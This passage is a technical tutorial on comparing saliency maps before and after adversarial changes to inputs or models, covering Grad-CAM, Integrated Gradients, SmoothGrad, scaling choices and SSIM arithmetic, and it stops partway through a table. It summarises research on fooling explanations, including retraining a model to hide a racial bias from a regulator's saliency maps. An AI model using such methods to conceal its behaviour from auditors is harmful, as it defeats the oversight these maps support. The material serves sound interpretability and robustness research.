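# Comparing saliency maps before and after an adversarial change with SSIM and peak overlap

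## Saliency maps, adversarial changes and the purpose of comparing them

A saliency map is an array that scores each pixel of an image by its importance to a model's output. Laid over the image as a heatmap, it marks the places on which a prediction supposedly depends, such as the dog's head when a network labels a photograph "boxer". Engineers use these maps to work out why an image classifier makes mistakes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer et al., 2018) mentions other hopes for explanation methods, including that they will help satisfy regulators and perhaps reveal biases that a model has learned.

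Those uses assume that the map stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. Researchers test this assumption with an adversarial change, a deliberate alteration of the input or the model meant to change the prediction, the map or both. They compute the map before and after the change, and often compare the two using the structural similarity index (SSIM), a measure from image quality assessment, and peak overlap, which counts the brightest pixels that both maps share. A low value shows that the map has changed, but whether the explanation has also become worse depends on what the adversary altered and on what the model now does.

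### Four attribution methods

An image classifier computes a score for each of its classes and predicts the class with the highest score. An attribution method turns one of those scores into a saliency map, and the class whose score it uses is the explained class. The explained class is usually, but not always, the predicted class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, one can compute a map for "cat" and another for "dog" from the same network.

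The simplest method is the plain gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so the size of the weight is the pixel's importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels. The map consists of the absolute values of these derivatives (for a colour image, the largest across the colour channels), and a single backward pass computes all of them. A tiny change to a bright pixel would change the score a lot.

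Plain gradient maps have a separate value for each pixel, and they are noisy. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) tracked the derivatives at one pixel while gradually adding a very small amount of random noise to the whole image. The derivatives fluctuated sharply, even though a person could not have told the first image from the last and the network classified every image along the way correctly.

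Integrated Gradients deals with a different weakness. A pixel can matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero, because the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ accounts for the whole output. Their remedy is to begin at a baseline input $x'$, for images usually a black one, move in a straight line to the actual input $x$, and add up the gradients of the output $F$ along the way:

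$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The values then sum to the difference between the network's output at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues also prove that no other path from baseline to input always treats interchangeable variables alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy of such methods, points out that proofs of this kind fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so the choice still rests on assumptions. The maps remain fine-grained. Because of the factor in front of the integral, a black pixel always scores zero when the baseline is black, however much the network relies on it. Traces of the picture can therefore show up in the map. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird in Integrated Gradients maps after replacing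 several blocks of the network's weights with random values.

SmoothGrad can be applied to any gradient-based method. It adds random noise to several copies of the image, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps. Smilkov and colleagues got the clearest maps with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the image's value range, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They concede that a clearer map is not necessarily more accurate, since the scattered bright pixels in a raw gradient map might be exactly the ones the network uses. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) applies SmoothGrad to its own maps and leaves the same question open eight years later.

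*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) computes its map from the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. It averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight, adds up the grids using those weights, and sets negative values in the sum to zero. In VGG-16, a widely used image network, the result has 14 × 14 cells and is interpolated to the size of the image. For an input of 224 × 224 pixels, each cell covers a block of 16 × 16. Grad-CAM maps are therefore coarse and smooth. They can show that the network's evidence for "cat" lies on the cat, but not which stripes or whiskers matter. Neighbouring pixels always have similar values, whereas in a gradient map they can differ completely.

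### An input altered to flip the prediction

The best-known adversarial change alters an image too slightly for a person to notice, yet makes the network name the wrong class. Selvaraju and colleagues tried one on a photograph of a cat and a dog. VGG-16 gave "boxer" a probability of 0.40 before the change. Afterward, it gave "airliner" more than 0.9999 and "boxer" about $10^{-20}$.

The meaning of a difference between the maps depends on which class they explain. If each map explains the class the network predicts, the earlier map shows the evidence for a boxer and the later one the evidence for an airliner. A large difference is then desirable, because the network has a new answer, presumably on new grounds, and a map that looked the same would hide this. If the explained class stays fixed, both maps show the evidence for a boxer, and a difference raises the question of why that evidence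 moved. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the classes fixed and found that the maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still picked out the right animals, which they took as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust to adversarial noise.

A less favourable reading is that the map outlines a dog even though the network gives the dog almost no probability. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) give a likely reason in *DiffGradCAM*. Grad-CAM starts from the raw score of a single class, whereas the probabilities depend only on the differences between the raw scores of all the classes. An attack that raises the score for "airliner" far enough will push the probability of "boxer" to almost nothing, even if the raw score for "boxer" and its Grad-CAM map hardly change. High similarity between two such maps is not evidence that the explanation has survived, because neither map explains why the network classified the image as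 "airliner".

### An input altered to move the map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for imperceptible alterations that displace the map as far as possible while the predicted class stays the same. In one example, the network still recognises a trailer truck, but the bright region of the map shifts from the truck to a cloud above it. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, changed maps markedly with access only to a model's predictions and explanations, not its internals. Both groups worry about medicine. A doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy could choose the wrong place even though the system's diagnosis is correct.

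Ghorbani and colleagues argue that a gradient map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the altered one. The maps differ because the sensitivity differs, so the change does not mean that the attribution method has failed, even though one might expect the same answer to have the same explanation. In a linear classifier the gradient is the same everywhere, so altering the image cannot change the map. In a deep network the boundary between classes is more like a surface of many flat facets set at angles to one another, and a small step can move an image from near one facet to near the next, where other pixels matter more.

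In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call it a logic trap to blame the attribution method for a changed map when the model's reasoning may have changed instead. An unchanged label is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning, because there are so few possible labels. With two classes, even random reasoning gives the same label half the time.

To show that this can happen, they built text classifiers in two stages. The first stage selects a fraction of the words and the second makes a prediction from only those words, so anyone can check which words the prediction rests on. They then searched for near-synonymous rewordings that kept the prediction but changed the selection. On a standard set of film-review sentences, with up to 10 per cent of the words replaced, 31.8 per cent of the sentences had a reworded version whose selected words did not overlap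 with the original selection. With 20 per cent replaced, the figure was 50.5 per cent. Because the search targeted such cases and the models were built for this purpose, the percentages do not measure how often an attack on an image classifier's map also changes the classifier's grounds. However, the results show that an unchanged label does not prove that the grounds are unchanged.

Sometimes, though, the saliency method itself clearly causes part of the change in the map. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) added mild random noise to images of handwritten digits. The probability of the predicted class barely changed, but the explanations varied considerably. They varied most for LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's responses to many perturbed copies of the input. The network and the noise were the same for every method, so the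 extra variation in LIME's maps must come from LIME.

A large difference between the maps therefore counts against the explanation when both the prediction and the model's reasons for it have stayed the same. The second condition is harder to establish. Ju and colleagues suggest running such tests on models trained to resist adversarial inputs and leaving out low-confidence predictions, which makes a hidden change of reasoning less likely but does not rule it out. Whether the model's reasoning changed may not matter to a doctor using the maps to guide a biopsy, because maps that point to different tissue in two indistinguishable scans are a poor guide to where the disease is, even if each accurately shows the model's reasoning.

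### A model altered to give misleading maps

An adversary can also retrain the network instead of changing the images. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) imagine a developer whose income-prediction model relies on race. The developer adjusts the model to hide the bias from its saliency maps, without removing it, and submits that version to the regulator. When Heo and colleagues tried this on census data, accuracy stayed essentially the same, but the explanation no longer showed race and sex as important. They distinguish passive fooling, which makes the maps uninformative (for example, bright along the edges of every picture), from active fooling, which makes the maps highlight the wrong object, such as a fire engine when the explained class is "African elephant".

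Since the input is identical before and after, any difference between the maps must come from the model. The retrained model may rely on the same features as before, which would make the new map misleading, or the retraining may have changed what it relies on, in which case the new map could be accurate. We cannot tell which from equal accuracy, because accuracy measures only how often the model is correct.

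Sundararajan and colleagues show that two networks that give the same output for every possible input also have the same gradients. If the plain gradient map of an image has changed, the original and the retrained network must therefore respond differently to small changes in that image, even if they label every test photograph alike. Grad-CAM uses a layer inside the network, so its maps can differ between two networks whose outputs are always the same. Whichever map is used, the regulator needs to know whether the model's answer would change if the applicant's race did, and finding out requires testing the model itself.

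There are also model changes that should alter the map. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, which destroys everything it has learned, and compared the maps from before and after using SSIM and other measures. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, hardly changed. This high similarity discredited them as explanations, because it showed that they could not have depended much on what the network had learned.

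The comparison can also be useful when the change isn't adversarial. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) compared maps before and after quantization, which stores a network's weights with fewer bits so that it runs on small devices. For EfficientNet-B0 at 8 bits, the average SSIM was 0.64 between Grad-CAM maps and 0.20 between LIME maps. They treat such drops as a sign that the model's reasoning has shifted, and they may be right. But the two averages differ even though the network and the change are the same, so the score also depends on the method that made the maps.

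### Two questions and two scores

People who compare saliency maps usually want to know whether the overall pattern has changed and whether the most important places have moved. SSIM measures how similar the overall patterns are. It compares the means, variances and covariance of two images within small windows and averages the results into a score of at most 1. Peak overlap compares the most important places by measuring the share of the most salient pixels that the two maps have in common.

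SSIM and peak overlap can give different results. If the faint speckle across the background of a gradient map is rearranged while the bright patch on the tumour stays in place, SSIM may fall sharply while peak overlap barely changes. A doctor would care about the patch, but someone checking whether a compressed network still behaves like the original might care about the speckle too, so Rabbi and colleagues report SSIM alongside an overlap score for the top 20 per cent of pixels.

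Both scores are calculated only from two arrays. They do not use the prediction, the explained class or the model's actual grounds, so anyone who reports a low score has to supply these separately. They also do not use judgements from people who read the maps. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes measures such as SSIM as useful proxies that do not directly measure whether people find an explanation understandable.

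Papers on adversarial attacks also use SSIM to compare the original image with the altered image, as Pesce and colleagues do. In that comparison, a value near 1 means that the alteration is hard to see. It does not measure how similar the saliency maps are.

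## Preparing the two maps for comparison

An attribution method returns an array of raw numbers. Before computing a score, a researcher has to choose which class to explain, what to do with negative values, how to scale the maps and at what resolution to compare them. Different choices can produce very different scores for the same attack on the same network.

### The explained class

If each map explains the predicted class, and the adversarial change shifts the prediction from "boxer" to "airliner", the two maps differ in both image and class, and the score mixes the two effects. A third map, for "airliner" on the original image, separates them because it differs from the original "boxer" map only in the class it explains.

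Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, measured that class effect without any attack. For each photograph, they computed one map for the network's most probable class and another for the runner-up, and calculated the share of the top 5 per cent of pixels that the two maps had in common. They tested whether the median share was below one half. For Grad-CAM, it was significantly below one half on DenseNet-201 (p < 0.0001), but not on ConvNeXt-Large (p = 0.87), ResNet-50 or VGG-19 (both p = 1). Because the test was one-sided, a p-value near 1 suggests an overlap of more than half.

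If each map is computed for the class the network predicts, the overlap on DenseNet could be low even if the attack did not move the evidence for any class. On ResNet, the overlap could stay high even though the prediction has changed. The effect may be larger under attack, because a network's top two classes are often more alike than classes such as boxer and airliner. The effect also depends on the layer from which Grad-CAM takes its feature maps. When Williamson and colleagues switched from DenseNet's last convolutional layer to its final normalisation layer, the p-value for Grad-CAM rose from below 0.0001 to 1.

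Another option is to explain the attacker's target class in both maps. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) computes Grad-CAM for the target and notes that the map's meaning depends on whether the attack succeeds. If it does, the map marks evidence for the class the network now predicts. If it fails, the map marks regions that support the target, but too weakly for the network to predict it. Comparing maps for the target class ("airliner") can therefore reveal changes that maps for the original class ("boxer") miss. These include changes from the attacks Piland and colleagues warn about, which raise a rival class's score without changing the prediction.

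Some methods don't use a class. *Eigen-CAM* (2020) builds its map from the principal components of the feature maps. On two photographs altered by an attack, its maps stayed almost identical while those of Grad-CAM changed. A map that ignores the class cannot show that the model's answer has changed, so this stability is easily mistaken for robustness.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* avoids the problem by using only noise that preserves the predicted class, so its results do not extend to attacks that flip the prediction.

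Even with the class fixed, a researcher can explain its raw score or its probability. If $z_k$ is the raw score of class $k$ and $p_k$ its probability, the gradient of the probability of class $c$ is

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k p_k\,\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

In the airliner example of Selvaraju and colleagues, the probability of "boxer" fell almost to zero, which makes the map's values tiny. Scaling makes the map visible again, but "airliner" now has nearly all the probability, so the bracket is roughly the "boxer" gradient minus the "airliner" gradient. The map then shows what favours a boxer over an airliner, whereas the earlier map showed what favoured a boxer over the other likely classes. Raw scores do not have this problem. The best default for testing whether an explanation survived an attack is therefore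 to compute both maps from the raw score of the original class, and to compare maps for the new class separately.

### Signed or absolute values

In an Integrated Gradients map, a pixel's value is positive if the pixel raised the class score relative to the baseline and negative if it lowered the score. Taking absolute values keeps the strength of the effect but discards its direction. Grad-CAM maps do not need this step because the method already sets negative values to zero.

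A dispute in 2018 showed how much this can matter. In the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced networks' weights with random values, starting at the output layer and working down. They compared the maps from before and after using Spearman rank correlation, which ranks each map's pixels by importance and correlates the ranks. Integrated Gradients maps of handwritten digits kept a correlation of nearly 1, which suggested that the method was largely insensitive to what the network had learned.

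Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the result to two choices in the analysis, taking absolute values and including black pixels. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero as the randomisation proceeded. Black pixels always score zero with a black baseline, and they make up about 80 per cent of a typical digit image. These shared zeros inflate a rank correlation. For example, two random positive vectors that are zero in the same half of their positions correlate at more than 0.8.

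When Sundararajan and Taly kept the absolute values but left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped sharply and levelled off at around 0.4. They attributed the remaining correlation to how Integrated Gradients multiplies each averaged gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so that bright pixels tend to rank high in both maps. Two maps made with random gradients had an average correlation of 0.424. Their reply covers only Integrated Gradients on handwritten digits, and they claim only that the experiment had not shown the method to be untrustworthy, not that the method is trustworthy.

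*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which appeared later that year and replaced the workshop paper, reports both versions. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input, which multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, stayed similar by absolute rank correlation. Without absolute values, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The maps still highlighted many of the same pixels, but the signs showing whether those pixels counted for or against the class had been reshuffled. SSIM gave a similar result to the absolute correlation, even though they computed it on signed maps. Keeping the sign therefore does not guarantee that SSIM will detect a change of sign.

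There is a strong case for using signed values with Integrated Gradients, because the sign is part of what the method measures. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) also favour signed scores in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The choice is less clear for plain gradients. Gradients over the fur may have opposite signs for a dark dog on snow and a pale dog on asphalt, even though the network recognises both dogs by their outline. This is a good reason to ignore the sign when comparing different photographs, but a weaker one when both maps come from nearly the same photograph, because the dog's colour has not changed.

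Absolute values are still appropriate if users see only absolute values. A doctor looking at a single-colour heatmap cannot see a change of sign. The choice also affects peak overlap, because the top pixels of a signed map are the ones that most support the class, while the top pixels of an absolute map include strong evidence against it. Computing both versions takes little extra computation. High absolute similarity with low signed similarity indicates that the same places matter but their role has changed.

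One can also set negative values to zero, as *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) does to compare models' maps with records of where people looked. This makes sense for gaze records because they have no negative values. When comparing maps from before and after an attack, it would hide changes from weakly to strongly negative evidence.

### Scaling the values

Raw values can differ by orders of magnitude between methods and images, so most researchers rescale their maps. The table gives four common ways to do this, where $a$ is the value of a pixel and $N$ is the number of pixels. The last column shows how replacing one value with 20 affects all the others in a map of 224 × 224 pixels whose values were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

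| Scaling | New value | Effect of one pixel at 20 on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max | $(a - \min)/(\max - \min)$ | shrink to a twentieth |
| Clipping at the 99th percentile, then min-max | as above, with larger values set to the 99th percentile | almost none |
| Root second moment | $a \big/ \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}\sum a^2}$ | shrink by about 1 per cent |
| Unit sum | $a \big/ \sum a$ | shrink by less than 0.1 per cent |

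Min-max scaling is popular because it puts every map between 0 and 1, but it depends on only two pixels, the lowest and the highest. In the example, the rest of the map lies between 0 and 0.05 after the change. Such outliers are common in practice. Smilkov and colleagues observed that a few pixels in gradient maps have values far enough above the average to throw off a colour scale completely, and found that capping values at the 99th percentile was sufficient to prevent this. Compressing the range of values in only one of the maps also changes SSIM, by an amount that depends on SSIM's stabilising constants.

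Binder and colleagues give a statistical reason to avoid the maximum. For many distributions, it does not converge as the sample grows, and it varies widely from one sample to the next. For example, the largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.5, and the largest of 10,000 about 3.9. They also distinguish scaling for display, which needs a bounded range and visible colours, from scaling for comparison. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, likewise call minimum and maximum values almost arbitrary across attribution methods.

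Min-max scaling also moves zero, which is a drawback for signed maps. If values run from −1 to 3, a pixel that contributes nothing ends up at 0.25. If the attack lowers the minimum to −3, the same pixel ends up at 0.5, and the whole inactive background seems to have changed. Dividing by a single number leaves zero in place. Binder and colleagues divide by the root second moment rather than the standard deviation, which measures distance from the map's mean, because zero stands for no contribution in the methods they consider, while the mean has no particular meaning. The scaled map has no fixed maximum, so anyone computing SSIM must choose a value range.

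Clipping works well for SSIM but not for peak overlap, because in a 224 × 224 map it gives about 500 of the most salient pixels the same value, so they can no longer be ranked. Peak overlap depends only on the order of the values, so it can use the raw maps without scaling. Unit-sum scaling turns each value into a share of total importance, which is easy to interpret if no value is negative. In a signed map, positive and negative values can nearly cancel, and dividing by a sum close to zero inflates every value.

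The maps can also be scaled together or separately. Suppose an attack reduces every value to a tenth. Min-max scaling each map separately makes them identical, so SSIM is 1 even though the total importance has fallen by 90 per cent. In the experiment with handwritten digits, Sundararajan and Taly saw the sum of the Integrated Gradients values approach zero as they randomised the network, because the score for the original class had collapsed. Min-max scaling hid this change in the pictures. Adebayo and colleagues, who scaled their maps to between −1 and 1, acknowledge that this hides the sum but argue that it does not affect how people perceive the maps. That may be true, but a numerical comparison can also include differences that people do not perceive.

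*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods, takes absolute values and min-max scales every map so that its measures reflect where importance lies rather than arbitrary differences in scale. This makes sense when the maps come from different methods. But maps from before and after an attack on the input come from the same method and network, so they share units and a difference in magnitude is meaningful.

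Other imaging fields use a shared scale for this purpose. *Residual diffusion for fine-structure enhancement in low-count accelerator-based muon imaging* (2026) divides both images of each pair by the same constant so that the difference between them stays meaningful. The constant is the largest 99.9th percentile among 50 images of the statistically more stable kind, plus a 10 per cent margin. The equivalent for saliency maps is to scale both maps by a constant taken from the map from before the adversarial change.

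Putting both maps on a shared scale can mislead when the adversary alters the model. Doubling all the weights and biases in a network's last layer doubles every raw score and every gradient without changing any label. On a shared scale, the two maps would then differ greatly even though their pattern of importance is identical. A practical solution is to divide each map by its own root mean square (RMS) before computing SSIM, and to report the ratio of the two RMS values next to the score.

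Min-max scaling fails if a map is blank, because it divides zero by zero. Grad-CAM returns only zeros when it detects no positive evidence for the explained class, which an attack may well cause. Leaving out such images without reporting it would remove some of the most severe changes from the average.

### Colour channels and resolution

A gradient map of a colour image has three values per pixel, and there are several ways to merge them. For a pixel with the values 0.5, −0.5 and 0.1 for red, green and blue, the sum is 0.1, the sum of absolute values is 1.1, the largest absolute value is 0.5, and the square root of the sum of squares is about 0.71. Adding signed values lets opposite effects cancel, so this pixel could be among the most salient under one method and near the bottom under another. Taking the absolute value after summing does not undo the cancellation.

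Grad-CAM maps have one value per location on a coarse grid. The size of the grid depends on the chosen layer, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) notes. Many networks give a 7 × 7 grid for an input of 224 × 224 pixels. Enlarging the map to the input size gives 50,176 pixels but still only 49 independent values, each standing for a block of 32 × 32 pixels. Bilinear interpolation, the usual method, fills in the rest with weighted averages of neighbouring cells, which makes the map smoother without adding information.

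Enlarging a Grad-CAM map changes what the scores measure. The top 5 per cent of an enlarged 7 × 7 map is about 2,500 pixels, the area of two and a half cells, so peak overlap depends mostly on where the two or three strongest cells lie. In a gradient map, the same 2,500 pixels can be scattered across the image, so an overlap of 60 per cent means something different for each method. Comparing Grad-CAM maps at their original size avoids the false appearance of detail, but limits the SSIM window to seven cells wide.

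To compare the methods fairly, one can reduce the finer map to the coarser grid. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) examined attribution maps at several resolutions for CLIP, a network that links images to text, and for versions trained to resist adversarial inputs. The maps of the resistant versions changed more as the grid became coarser, so how much the networks seem to differ depends on the resolution. The main analysis kept the largest value in each block, which might favour isolated pixels, but the contrast remained when the analysis was repeated with block averages.

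### Settings to report

Some papers describe their preparation in enough detail to repeat it. Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, sum the absolute values over the colour channels, cap the result at the 99th percentile and rescale it to between 0 and 1. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* refers to Adebayo and colleagues for its SSIM test but does not give its own sign, scaling or channel settings. Naming a software option is not enough either. In the evaluation software behind *Playing the network backward* (2026), the "normalise" option divides by the largest absolute value, where many readers would expect min-max scaling.

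A paper that compares saliency maps should state:

- the explained class in each map, whether the map explains its raw score or its probability, and how many predictions flipped;
- the attribution method with its own settings, such as the layer for Grad-CAM, the baseline for Integrated Gradients, or the noise level and number of copies for SmoothGrad;
- the rule for merging colour channels;
- whether the values are signed, absolute or positive only, and whether this step comes before or after the merger;
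- the scaling formula, any clipping percentile, and whether the maps share a scale;
- the original resolution of the maps, the resolution at which the comparison takes place, and the method of enlargement or reduction;
- the number of blank maps and what happened to them.

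## Computing SSIM on a pair of saliency maps

Once both maps are arrays of the same size, one line of code can compute their SSIM. The result depends on a value range, two constants and a window, and a mistake in the value range alone can change the score from −0.98 to 0.997.

### What SSIM was designed to measure

Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, wanted to predict how good a distorted photograph looks next to its original. The usual measure at the time, the mean squared error (the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixels), predicts this poorly. To illustrate, they distorted a photograph of a boat in several ways that all gave the same mean squared error. SSIM was 0.99 for a uniform shift in brightness and 0.92 for stretched contrast, but about 0.70 for a blurred version and for a heavily compressed one, both of which look far worse.

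In a photograph, the brightness of a surface is the product of the light that falls on it and the share that it reflects, so a change in lighting alters brightness and contrast but not the shapes of objects. Wang and colleagues therefore designed SSIM to compare structure separately from brightness and contrast. They tested it against people's ratings of 344 compressed versions of 29 photographs, and it predicted the ratings better than the three other measures they tried.

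Wang and colleagues point out that SSIM can compare any two signals, so it can be computed on saliency maps, but most of the justification for it does not carry over. A saliency map has no lighting, and if a region becomes half as bright, the attribution method has assigned it half as much importance. The volunteers also rated photographs rather than heatmaps, so we cannot use their ratings to judge how serious a change in an explanation is when SSIM is 0.7.

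Wang and colleagues also assume that the two signals are nonnegative and aligned. Signed saliency maps break the first assumption, and a shifted input breaks the second. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* (Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues, 2026) compares heatmaps for photographs of skin lesions with heatmaps for mildly altered copies. The alterations included a random shift of up to six pixels. A good heatmap should move with the lesion, but SSIM compares fixed positions, so this movement lowers the score. The effect is probably small for smooth heatmaps and larger for those with hard edges.

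### The formula

Take a small window at the same position in maps $A$ and $B$. Let $\bar{A}$ and $\bar{B}$ be the mean values in that window, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ the variances, and $\sigma_{AB}$ the covariance, which is positive when pixels that are high in one map tend to be high in the other. SSIM has a luminance part $l$, a contrast part $c$ and a structure part $s$:

$$l = \frac{2\bar{A}\bar{B} + C_1}{\bar{A}^2 + \bar{B}^2 + C_1}, \qquad c = \frac{2\sigma_A\sigma_B + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}, \qquad s = \frac{\sigma_{AB} + C_3}{\sigma_A\sigma_B + C_3}$$

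The luminance part compares the means, and the contrast part compares how much the values vary. The structure part compares the pattern, and without its constant it would be the ordinary correlation coefficient. Wang and colleagues set $C_3 = C_2/2$, so that the product of the three parts simplifies to

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\bar{A}\bar{B} + C_1)(2\sigma_{AB} + C_2)}{(\bar{A}^2 + \bar{B}^2 + C_1)(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2)}$$

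The stabilising constants are $C_1 = (0.01L)^2$ and $C_2 = (0.03L)^2$, where $L$ is the value range, the difference between the highest and lowest possible values. $L$ is 255 for an 8-bit image, 1 for a map scaled to between 0 and 1, and 2 for a signed map scaled to between −1 and 1.

The constants prevent division by numbers close to zero. An earlier version of SSIM, the universal quality index, had no constants and gave unstable results in nearly flat regions. Wang and colleagues call the factors 0.01 and 0.03 "somewhat arbitrary" and found that other values made little difference to their results on photographs. The constants have more influence in a saliency map with large faint regions. Where the means are below about 1 per cent of the value range, or the standard deviations below about 3 per cent, the constants affect the score more than the data do. A window that is empty in both maps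 scores exactly 1.

A rearrangement makes the formula easier to interpret:

$$\text{SSIM} = \left(1 - \frac{(\bar{A} - \bar{B})^2}{\bar{A}^2 + \bar{B}^2 + C_1}\right)\left(1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(A - B)}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}\right)$$

Each bracket subtracts a squared difference divided by the size of the values involved. SSIM therefore measures relative change, so the same absolute difference lowers it more where the values are small. Nilsson and Akenine-Möller (2020), in *Understanding SSIM*, review earlier work that found that SSIM without its constants is closely related mathematically to the mean squared error within each window. Because the mean squared error does not reflect human perception, they doubt that SSIM does.

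Wang and colleagues use an 11 × 11 pixel window that moves across the image one pixel at a time. The pixel weights follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels, so most of the weight lies within three pixels of the centre. An earlier version used an 8 × 8 window with equal weights, which left blocky artefacts in the map of local scores. Their program uses only windows that fit entirely inside the image, so a 224 × 224 map has 214 × 214 = 45,796 windows. The final score is the unweighted average of the window scores.

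Scores lie between −1 and 1, though the constants prevent them from reaching −1. According to *DSSIM* (2022), which adapts SSIM to floating-point data, only identical images score 1, and images without negative values score below 0 only where their covariance is negative. SSIM is symmetric, as *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) notes, so swapping the maps from before and after an attack does not change the score.

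### One window by hand

This example uses a window of four pixels from a map scaled to between 0 and 1, so $C_1 = 0.0001$ and $C_2 = 0.0009$. To keep the sums short, the pixels have equal weight and the variances are population variances, which divide by the number of pixels. The window $A = (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6)$ has a mean of 0.3. The deviations from the mean are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, so the variance is $0.20/4 = 0.05$.

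First compare $A$ with its reverse, $B = (0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0)$. The means and variances are the same, so the luminance and contrast parts are both 1. The products of the deviations are −0.09, −0.01, −0.01 and −0.09, which gives a covariance of −0.05:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2(-0.05) + 0.0009}{0.05 + 0.05 + 0.0009} = \frac{-0.0991}{0.1009} \approx -0.98$$

Now compare $A$ with half of itself, $B = (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3)$. The mean of $B$ is 0.15, its variance is 0.0125, and the covariance is 0.025:

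$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2(0.3)(0.15) + 0.0001}{0.09 + 0.0225 + 0.0001} \times \frac{2(0.025) + 0.0009}{0.05 + 0.0125 + 0.0009} = \frac{0.0901}{0.1126} \times \frac{0.0509}{0.0634} \approx 0.64$$

The structure part is 1 here because the pattern is the same. The pixels keep their order and the fourth is still the peak, so the two windows are identical under any rank-based score. The drop to 0.64 comes entirely from the luminance and contrast parts, each about 0.80.

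### How one pixel can bring the score down to 0.5

Suppose that $B$ is $A$ multiplied by a positive factor $r$, and that the constants are small enough to neglect. The mean and the standard deviation both change by the factor $r$, so the luminance and contrast parts are equal:

$$\text{SSIM} \approx \left(\frac{2r}{1 + r^2}\right)^2$$

Doubling every value in one map lowers the score as much as halving every value. The score is 0.5 when the scale factor $r$ is $\sqrt{2} - 1 \approx 0.41$ or $\sqrt{2} + 1 \approx 2.41$.

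Applying min-max scaling to each map separately can lower SSIM across the image even when only one pixel has changed. If a map has values from 0 to 1 and an adversarial change raises a single pixel to 2.41, min-max scaling divides the entire second map by 2.41. SSIM then falls to about 0.5 in every window with enough signal to make the constants negligible, although only 121 of the 45,796 windows contain the altered pixel. By contrast, at most one of the about 2,500 pixels in the top 5 per cent drops out of that set.

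In these windows, SSIM would be about 0.85 if the new maximum were 1.5 times the old one, 0.64 if it were twice as large, 0.36 if three times and 0.15 if five times. The map's average SSIM falls less if many windows are empty. Smilkov and colleagues observed that such outliers are common in gradient maps, so anyone who sees a low SSIM after min-max scaling should first compare the raw maxima, because scaling alone could explain the low score.

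Dehghani and colleagues scale each heatmap separately to between 0 and 1 before computing SSIM, so this effect could affect their scores. Using the first map's scale for both maps prevents it, and in this example so does clipping at the 99th percentile.

An outlier present in both maps has the opposite effect. If the outlier is 20 times as large as the next highest value, min-max scaling turns the window $A$ into (0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03), whose variance of 0.000125 is well below $C_2$. The SSIM between $A$ and its reverse is then about 0.57 instead of −0.98. The patterns are still exact opposites, but the score rises because the constants are now large relative to the data.

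### Choosing the value range

The same thing happens throughout the map if $L$ is too large. Code written for 8-bit images may have a value range of 255 built in. With that setting, $C_1$ is about 6.5 and $C_2$ about 58.5, whereas the variance in a window of values between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25. For the reversed window,

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{-0.1 + 58.5225}{0.1 + 58.5225} \approx 0.997$$

The table gives the scores for three versions of the window $A$ with the correct value range and with two wrong ones.

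| Window compared with (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6) | $L = 1$ (correct) | $L = 2$ | $L = 255$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed: (0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0) | −0.98 | −0.93 | 0.997 |
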